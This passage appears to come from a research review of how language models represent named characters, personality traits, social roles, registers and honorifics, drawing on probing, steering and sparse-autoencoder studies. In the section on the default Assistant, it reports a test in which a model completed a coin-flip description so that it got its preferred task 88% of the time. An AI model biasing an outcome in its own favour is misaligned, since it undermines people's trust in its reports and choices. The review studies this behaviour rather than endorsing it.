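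Biber's dimensions offer a way to check whether the vector changes register or only adds slang. If it changes register in Biber's sense, the steered completions should also shift towards the grammar of conversation, with more pronouns and fewer nouns. If it only adds words like "dope", they should keep the grammar of an essay. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) emphasises that Biber's dimensions reflect grammatical patterns largely independent of the words' content, so a change of register should be visible even with every slang word deleted.

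### Steering a "style" that is really an emotion

Research on steering often uses "style" much more broadly than linguists use "register". Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) define style in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* as how something is said rather than what is said, and they include formality, politeness, persona and emotion. The styles they tested were six emotions: joy, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise.

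They computed a steering vector for each emotion from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the average for the other categories from the average for that emotion. They added the vector to every layer of a Llama 3 model while it responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. Then 190 people rated the emotions in the texts from 0 to 7, an unusually thorough check on whether readers notice the effects of steering.

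| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | At the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Moderate steering intensified most of the emotions while keeping the texts easy to understand, but stronger steering damaged the texts. Joy peaked at 4.63 just before the strongest setting. The automatic classifier failed to detect some of what readers saw. When the researchers steered towards anger, it registered only a small rise in anger and a larger rise in disgust.

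These results show that difference-of-means vectors can produce emotions that people recognise, but they are limited evidence about register. A disgusted Reddit comment is likely to mention something disgusting, so the vector may change what the model writes about as well as how it writes. It may also carry Reddit's informality, though subtracting the other emotions should remove most of that. Researchers could test whether emotion and register are separate by steering a formal letter with a joy vector, then with a formality vector, and having people rate its mood and formality each time. There would be a double dissociation if the joy vector made the letter happier but no less formal, and the formality vector changed its register but not its mood.

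### When politeness depends on who is listening

English speakers can often avoid choosing a level of respect. A Hindi speaker who wants to say "She is a doctor" has to choose between an honorific form, "ve chikitsak hain", and a plain one, "vaha chikitsak hai". Bengali speakers face the same kind of choice when talking about someone, and they also have three words for "you". "Apni" is for elders, strangers and people in authority, "tumi" is for peers and for speaking politely to someone junior, and "tui" is for close friends, siblings and children.

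Japanese can mark more than one relationship at a time. *J-UniMorph* (2024) lists polite, respectful and humble forms. The polite form mainly shows courtesy to the listener. The respectful form raises the person who performs an action, and the humble form lowers the speaker in relation to the person the action affects. A junior employee who tells a colleague about the company president's visit may therefore need respectful verbs for someone who isn't present.

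Honorifics complicate the prediction that a register's signature should survive a change of speaker. When a Bangladeshi teacher and pupil talk, the pupil might use the pronoun "apni" and the teacher "tumi". The topic and setting are the same for both, so the general level of formality alone can't determine the pronoun. The model must also represent who is speaking to whom.

Researchers should distinguish the form of an honorific from the relationship that calls for it. The form is often easy to read from the text. *LoCar* (2026) used language models to judge Korean replies. The models confused two neighbouring polite styles, but adding a simple check of word endings raised their agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. A probe that detects an honorific the model has already written therefore has almost no room to improve on a simple check of the text, so it is more useful to probe the model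 before it writes the honorific.

### What models do with honorifics

Most of the evidence is behavioural. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, could choose the right Bengali form of address for a scene. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 81%. On the pronoun questions, most models were too polite much more often than too familiar, and the mistakes were concentrated in scenes where an elder spoke to someone younger or the setting was informal.

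A model that tended to choose "apni" whatever the relationship would make exactly these mistakes. It would choose correctly when a pupil addressed a teacher but fail when the teacher replied. The better models must be doing more than that, but the pattern shows the risk of testing only one side of a relationship. The models also seemed insensitive to cases where two pronouns were acceptable. Of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could read, five typically put nearly all of the probability on one pronoun.

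Third-person honorifics depend on who is mentioned, so a model may need information about that person. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, found honorific forms in 86.6% of 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles and 77.9% of 10,000 Hindi ones. Famous people received them more often than infamous ones, and adults more often than children. Men received them more often than women, especially in Hindi.

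The researchers then had six models write about people with given attributes, such as age, gender and fame, either with or without a name. GPT-4o's honorifics varied less with fame, age and gender when the prompt left out the name, even though it still listed those attributes. A name may therefore influence the honorific through what the model already knows about the person, which would mean that entity recall contributes to the choice of register. This evidence is tentative because GPT-4o also labelled the honorifics, and its labels agreed only moderately with people's in Bengali. The paper uses "probing" to mean prompting the models and reading their answers, not training probes on activations.

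Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, used a design that would be worth reusing. They told GPT-3 who should use honorifics for whom and had it correct the verbs. In one example, the narrator respects Kimura, and both respect Takahashi. If the narrator quotes Takahashi as saying "Kimura is going home", the verb inside the quotation should be plain, because Takahashi doesn't use honorifics for Kimura. Without the quotation marks, the verb should be honorific, because the narrator is now describing Kimura.

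After further training on 273 examples, GPT-3 was correct on 99% of simple sentences but only 29% of sentences with direct speech. It seems to have learned that Kimura gets an honorific without tracking who was speaking. GPT-3 is long out of date, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. But the sentences are still well suited to comparing activations, because quotation marks change whose relationship determines the honorific while the people, the topic and nearly all the words stay the same.

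### One look inside a Japanese model

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. Each of 56 items had two versions of a scenario that called for different honorifics. A probe at layer 15, applied at the end of the prompt before the model had written any honorific, identified the version with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for a random direction.

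This is the right place to look, but the probe may have relied on the wording of the scenarios. A prompt that mentions a client's senior manager uses different words from one that mentions a friend, and Braun didn't report how well a classifier could do from the words alone. That baseline matters because a high score can reflect other differences between the prompts. In the same study, a probe for indirect refusals reached 95.3%, but Braun dismissed the result, partly because the two versions of those prompts differed in more than politeness.

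Braun's behavioural check is inconclusive because its reported figures can't all be right. The model reportedly changed its preferred honorific between the two versions of a scenario for 92.9% of items, but it preferred the correct one only 55.4% of the time in one version and 33.9% in the other. If the preference changes with the scenario, the model is either correct in both versions or wrong in both. Only the remaining 7.1% of items could make the two accuracies differ, so the gap should be at most 7.1 points, but it is 21.5.

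Another of Braun's tests, which may be more informative about relationships, used pairs of Japanese verbs such as "ageru" and "kureru", which both mean "give" but differ in whose side the speaker takes. The probe found no trace of this distinction at the end of the prompt, but the model produced the right verb 82.1% of the time in one version of the scenarios and 76.8% in the other. The model may compute the relationship only when it has to produce the verb, just as the models in Qin and colleagues' experiments usually combined family links only when a question required it. But with so few items, the probe could easily have missed a signal that was there.

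Braun didn't steer or patch the model, and Kialy and colleagues didn't report whether their steering changed honorifics in Japanese or Hindi. Their completions could help show what an informality vector changes. If it removed polite verb endings from Japanese sentences even when they weren't about anyone in particular, it would be changing the general level of politeness. That still wouldn't show whether the model represents who deserves respect.

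A Bengali teacher and pupil could provide a better test. Both prompts would say that Salma teaches Rafi, but in one she would speak to him and in the other he would speak to her. Researchers would first confirm that the model has Salma say "tumi" and Rafi say "apni", then apply a role-swap vector computed from other teachers and pupils. If this swapped the pronouns without changing how formal the rest of each sentence was, the model would be selecting honorifics based on the relationship. If only a formality vector could change the pronouns, and it moved both speakers toward the same one, the model would be treating "apni" as just another formal word.

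## Studies that compare several categories in one model

Most experiments so far test one category at a time, in different models and at different layers. If a name matters in the early layers of one model and a trait matters in the late layers of another, the difference may come from the models rather than the categories. A fairer comparison would test several categories in the same model and measure them all in the same way.

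*Many Are My Names*, by Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, comes closest to comparing these categories in one model. It compares Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT as the default Assistant, as an assigned persona, and as the writer of a story with characters.

### An Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

The personas were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog called Poppy. The researchers started with 100 everyday remarks and rewrote each one to express each of 25 emotions, aimed at the model, the user or somebody else. This gave 7,500 messages for the Assistant and 30,000 for the personas. They also requested 5,000 stories in which a character expresses one of the emotions, for a total of 42,500 samples. Two thirds of the personas' messages were identical to the Assistant's apart from an opening line such as "You are Jane, an English teacher",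 so any difference in how the model handles these messages must come from that line.

The researchers recorded activations at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. They used the tokens between the user's message and the reply, along with the words "you" and "I". After decomposing the activations into sparse autoencoder features, they removed three kinds:

1. Features that were rarely active. The cutoff was 40% of samples for the tokens between turns and 60% for "you" and "I".
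2. Features that were about equally active for the Assistant, the four personas and the stories.
3. Features between turns that depended on phrasing, for example by disappearing when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as".

The evenness filter removes any feature whose activity across the six groups has an entropy above 0.95, where 1 means perfectly even. This threshold also removes some features that are clearly uneven. By the standard formula, a feature active in every Assistant sample and in half the samples from each other group would score about 0.98 and be removed. The remaining features show how the six speakers differ, but not how much they all have in common.

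The researchers then added and subtracted each feature at twice its peak activation while the model answered 12 prompts, four for each setting. The model gave three replies per prompt in each direction, for a total of 72 per feature. A second model compared these with unsteered replies. The researchers kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 replies in at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction. The second model's labels matched a human reader's on 92% of a sample of replies.

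### Manner and subject matter

These tests reduced tens of thousands of features to a few hundred. The table shows the four main kinds:

| Kind of feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative (more literary) | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone (formal, childlike, gritty) | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept (machinery, animals, teaching) | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |

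Tone features peak at layer 17, halfway through the model, while concept features are still increasing at layer 22. By layer 17, Jamy has features for "gritty" and "hard work", Jane for "friendly" and "teacher", and Poppy for "childlike".

Steering with random directions can also produce a tone, so the researchers ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer. Among those that passed, 8%, 10% and 5% had tone effects at the three layers, compared with 5%, 21% and 18% of the real features. Tone features at layer 9 are therefore no more common than expected by chance. The evidence is more convincing for tone features at the later layers and for concept features, which reached 21% of real features at layer 22, compared with 5% of random directions.

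Gemma therefore seems to represent a speaker's manner and subject matter with partly separate features, which become common at different depths. Most of the tone features also worked across speakers, with at least 94% of them at every layer having a consistent effect on the Assistant's replies. This fits the predictions for traits and registers.

However, the study's categories don't match the ones in this report. Its tone category includes both "formal", which is a register, and "friendly", which is a trait. Its "teacher" concept feature may represent teaching as a subject rather than the position of a teacher. The chemist vector from Potertì and colleagues had the same problem.

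The best evidence that style and identity can separate comes from comparing the personas with the Assistant. At layers 17 and 22, Jane and the Assistant shared about twice as many tone and concept features as expected by chance. But the features that induce the Assistant's traits and identity were most active in the robot. The Assistant therefore resembles a friendly teacher in style but a machine in identity. However, there are only a few Assistant-inducing features, and this pattern shows when features are active, not what happens when researchers remove them.

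### What personas keep and story characters lack

Four of the Assistant-inducing features at layer 9 make the Assistant interrupt, for instance to comment on how it would play the character. Other features change the persona itself, either by making it describe itself as an AI or by giving it the Assistant's habits, such as offering help.

These features remained active when the model played a persona. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. Another, for being an artificial system or a language model, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona. Except for the language-model feature, the features for the Assistant's traits and nature were active in at most 2.2% of story samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona, unlike a story character, is the Assistant with something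 added.

Differences in the dataset may explain part of this more simply. In the Assistant and persona settings, an emotional user is talking to the model. In the story setting, the user asks for a story and the emotion belongs to a character, so the model has nobody to comfort. The stories also used different characters from the role-play. A better comparison would have Poppy console an upset visitor in both settings. The dataset explanation is weaker for the language-model feature, which has no obvious use when the speaker is a dog.

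All the personas also shared a state that the Assistant mostly lacked, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. The researchers call this Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature linked to it was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of Jane's, and at least 97.5% of the samples for the other personas and the requested stories. Subtracting the feature brought back the Assistant's plain manner and simplified the character.

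This general mode could confound any attempt at a double dissociation. If an intervention on "Sherlock Holmes" also switched off the mode, the model could lose his biography, coldness and diction together. That would look like evidence for a single persona mechanism, even if each had its own mechanism that depended on the mode.

The researchers repeated the analysis with Llama 3.1 8B and a separately trained set of sparse autoencoders. The features for the Assistant's traits and nature were active in an average of 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of persona samples, but in no more than 0.1% of story samples. At the three layers, the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the personas and 0, 2 and 4 with the stories. So the result isn't specific to Gemma. But the Llama analysis used the same messages, so it also lacks an emotional user. It focused on the Assistant's features and the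 overlap between speakers, so the evidence for the order of tone and concept still comes only from Gemma.

### What the design leaves out

None of the personas is famous, so Gemma has no stored facts about Jamy or Poppy, and the study can't show what entity recall would add.

No prompt changed only the register either, so Poppy's "childlike" feature could come from her way of talking, her innocence or her being a dog. Asking the Assistant to reply in childlike language would show which of her features appear with the language alone.

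The researchers also didn't vary who Jane was talking to in a controlled way. Some messages imply that the user is one of her pupils, but no set of prompts compares a pupil with a headteacher. The design therefore can't distinguish Jane's position from her relationship to the user.

The interventions are also limited. In a preliminary check, deleting a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, probably because other features carried the same information. The researchers therefore relied on steering, which shows what a feature can produce. To show a double dissociation, they would have to delete whole groups of features and check which abilities remained.

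### Where personas diverge

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers where personas are most distinct. Their 14 "personas" were the Big Five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. For each persona, they gave 600 statements, half of which fitted it, to three models with 32 layers each, and recorded the activation at the last token of each statement.

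The two groups of statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the distance between the groups for agreeableness rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. Much of that rise may occur because activations tend to get longer as each layer adds to the running total. The silhouette score, which doesn't depend on length and has a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, so the groups do become more distinct, but by much less than the roughly 70-fold increase in distance.

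This seems to conflict with the tone features that appeared halfway through Gemma. *Steering at the Source* found a pattern similar to Gemma's in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction of a persona vector changed sharply after the attention step of layer 14 and then stayed stable to the end. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened at layer 20 of 28. The findings are compatible if layers around the middle set a trait's direction and later layers increase the separation. In that case, the layer with the greatest separation is a good place to read a trait, but not necessarily where the model computes it.

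Cintas and colleagues also looked for the positions in Llama's last layer that best identified each persona. The five ethical theories had 17.55% of the layer's 4,096 positions in common, compared with 9.42% for the political views and 7.62% for the personality traits. At the level of whole topics, ethics and personality shared no identifying positions, while politics and personality shared about 12%. The model may therefore represent beliefs and dispositions somewhat differently. The study did not include named characters, jobs or registers.

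This is weak evidence even for traits. The models read the statements but never spoke as the personas, and the label of a statement about being quiet and avoiding company is easy to guess from its wording. Cintas and colleagues didn't report how well the wording alone could separate the groups, and they didn't intervene on the activations. Good separation also doesn't guarantee influence on behaviour. For example, the occupational vectors that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found so weak in Llama had passed the same tests of stability and separability as Qwen's.

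### Crossing relational content with register

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, varied two factors independently, as a comparison of categories should. They gave 50 tasks to Qwen3.5-4B, all needing a command-line tool that always failed. After the model had tried at least five times and its next-token predictions had become less certain, they sent it a message.

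The message was either technical, suggesting a possible cause, or relational, reassuring the model that it wasn't at fault and could stop. Each kind came in an impersonal and a first-person version. These are the results:

| Message | Impersonal | First person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 8% gave up, 33.44 attempts | 12% gave up, 32.74 attempts |
| Relational | 14% gave up, 30.98 attempts | 36% gave up, 26.74 attempts |

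Santana and Vico conclude that the large effect requires both relational content and first-person wording. This claim depends on the interaction, which is how much more the wording matters when the content is relational. For the number of attempts, it is

(26.74 − 30.98) − (32.74 − 33.44) = −4.24 + 0.70 = −3.54

The p-value is 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For giving up, the interaction is (36 − 14) − (12 − 8) = 18 percentage points, but its p-value is 0.107. The researchers didn't correct either p-value for multiple tests. Doubling the smaller one, the simplest correction for two tests, would give 0.092.

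The first-person relational message led to significantly more giving up than either message with only one of those two features, but this could also happen if the effects added together. Addition would predict 8 + 4 + 6 = 18% giving up. The observed rate was 36%, so an interaction is plausible, but with 50 tasks the difference is only nine tasks. The evidence is stronger that content and wording each have an effect.

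The rewording also changed more than the register. Santana and Vico acknowledge that "You can stop if you want" gives permission more directly than "The option to stop is available". Both impersonal messages also began with the label "System notice", which may have changed who seemed to be speaking.

The evidence for the interaction is behavioural, but the internal measurements show a different pattern. The researchers trained probes for eight emotions on short stories and applied them after the message. On seven of the eight, the first-person and impersonal relational messages had similar effects. For example, the "resigned" score was 1.20 for the first-person message and 1.24 for the impersonal one, compared with 0.63 for both technical messages. A scrambled version of the first-person relational message scored 0.49, so the words alone don't explain the effect.

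The probe results suggest that the model represents a message's content partly separately from its register. However, the probes may not measure the same thing in a coding session as they did in stories. The researchers also didn't steer or patch the model to test whether the probed states affect its behaviour.

The main problem is that neither factor fully represents one of the four categories. "Relational" describes a reassuring message to the model, not a role the model plays, and "register" covers only the choice between first-person and impersonal wording. The same design would be more informative if the model played a teacher, addressed either a pupil or a headteacher, and wrote in either formal or casual language.

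### The default Assistant

The default Assistant is hard to classify because it fits every category at once. It may have a name, such as Claude, and it has a user to serve, a style that many people recognise, and traits. Zeng and colleagues found that two models showed six clinical virtues, including empathy and trustworthiness, without any steering. A psychologist had independently judged all six desirable.

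Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the Assistant is best understood as a character. In their account, a model first learns to simulate many personas from its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them. The Assistant would therefore be the same kind of thing as Sherlock Holmes, but with much more training.

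Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inside models. Features learned before post-training mostly still work afterwards, and features that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text can make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. The Assistant Axis also exists in models that haven't had post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. But they warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

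In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, without giving it any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model had used a stored fact about a named character to decide how to speak as that character. The research on entity recall does not show this step, and this experiment shows it only in the model's behaviour.

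*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides further evidence that the Assistant and other personas share machinery. A probe trained on the Assistant's choices between tasks also predicted the choices of very different personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along the probe's direction changed those choices. The direction seems to represent the preferences of whichever persona is speaking.

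The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* takes the opposing view. It starts from a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, asked whether a model writing John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realizes Kennedy and, if not, what makes the Assistant different.

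The essay argues that the Assistant describes the system producing the words more accurately than a character such as Kennedy does. A model playing Kennedy can't phone his wife or sign a cheque, and it knows programming languages he didn't, whereas a model playing the Assistant has real users, files and code to run. Training on tasks with real feedback should therefore favour the Assistant as a self-model. The essay also argues that current interpretability experiments probably can't settle what a model treats as its self. If a man came to believe he was Jesus, his brain would probably represent the world much as before, with only subtle changes in what it treated as the self.

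This is a fair objection to the evidence from shared features, because both views predict that features will be shared. But some findings do suggest that the Assistant has a special status. Gemma's language-model feature stayed active while the model played a dog, whereas nobody has reported a dog feature that stays active while it plays the Assistant. In Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' 30-turn conversations, occupational roles faded whether the researchers had assigned them by prompt or by steering.

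But these studies compare a role assigned in a sentence with one built up through extensive training, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that character training can deepen a role. A fair test would train one model to be the Assistant and another to be Kennedy, using the same amount of data and the same coding tasks. If the persona selection model is right, both roles should become equally stable. If the essay is right, the model playing Kennedy should be worse at predicting its own behaviour than the one playing the Assistant.

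Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect what the model writes for other speakers. In one test, the model completes a user's message describing a coin flip that will decide which of two tasks the model gets. 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the result that led to the task it preferred, and 1% of the time it chose the other result. The version without post-training was close to 50–50. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has preferences of its own outside any persona.

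Researchers who subtract the Assistant's activations to isolate a role therefore can't assume that those activations are a neutral baseline. The Assistant's register is especially hard to isolate. Danilov and colleagues found no feature that induced only that register, which seemed to return whenever they suppressed the immersive mode. If it does return, it may be what the model produces when no character is active, and it might have no direction of its own.

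### The six pairs

Four categories make six pairs, and researchers have contrasted every pair in some way. None of the contrasts is a double dissociation.

Bas and Novak's steering experiment covers the most categories with a single method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) ranks these categories by complexity and puts public figures at the top, because they combine speaking style, expertise, biographical knowledge and personality. The low steering score for public figures could therefore come from a failure in any of these, not only in recalling facts.

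*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports a dissociation between how closely a model's activations match a persona and how clearly its replies express it, not between the categories discussed here. Its two personas are a terse emergency nurse called Reyes and an anxious programming novice called Priya, so name, occupation, temperament and manner all change together.

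Character and trait are the pair closest to a double dissociation. Researchers can already intervene on characters through the single-entity neurons of Yona and colleagues, and on traits through persona vectors. But nobody has tried both interventions on a model playing a famous person and checked the facts it gives and its temperament after each one.

In the table, "social role" includes both positional and relational roles.

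| Pair | Contrasted? | Closest study and method | Double dissociation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named character and trait | Yes | Bas and Novak steered towards public figures and personality traits | No |
| Named character and social role | Partly | Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to compare historical individuals with generic figures | No |
| Named character and register | Partly | Bas and Novak steered towards public figures and formatting habits, but not full registers | No |
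| Trait and social role | Yes | Nagao and colleagues crossed them in prompts and scored the replies; *The Assistant Axis* mapped both in activations | No |
| Trait and register | Yes | Venkatesh and Kurapath steered agreeableness and formality, and both responded similarly | No |
| Social role and register | Yes for positional roles, partly for relational ones | *The Granularity Axis* varied social scale and formality and compared activations; Santana and Vico crossed relational messages with wording | No |
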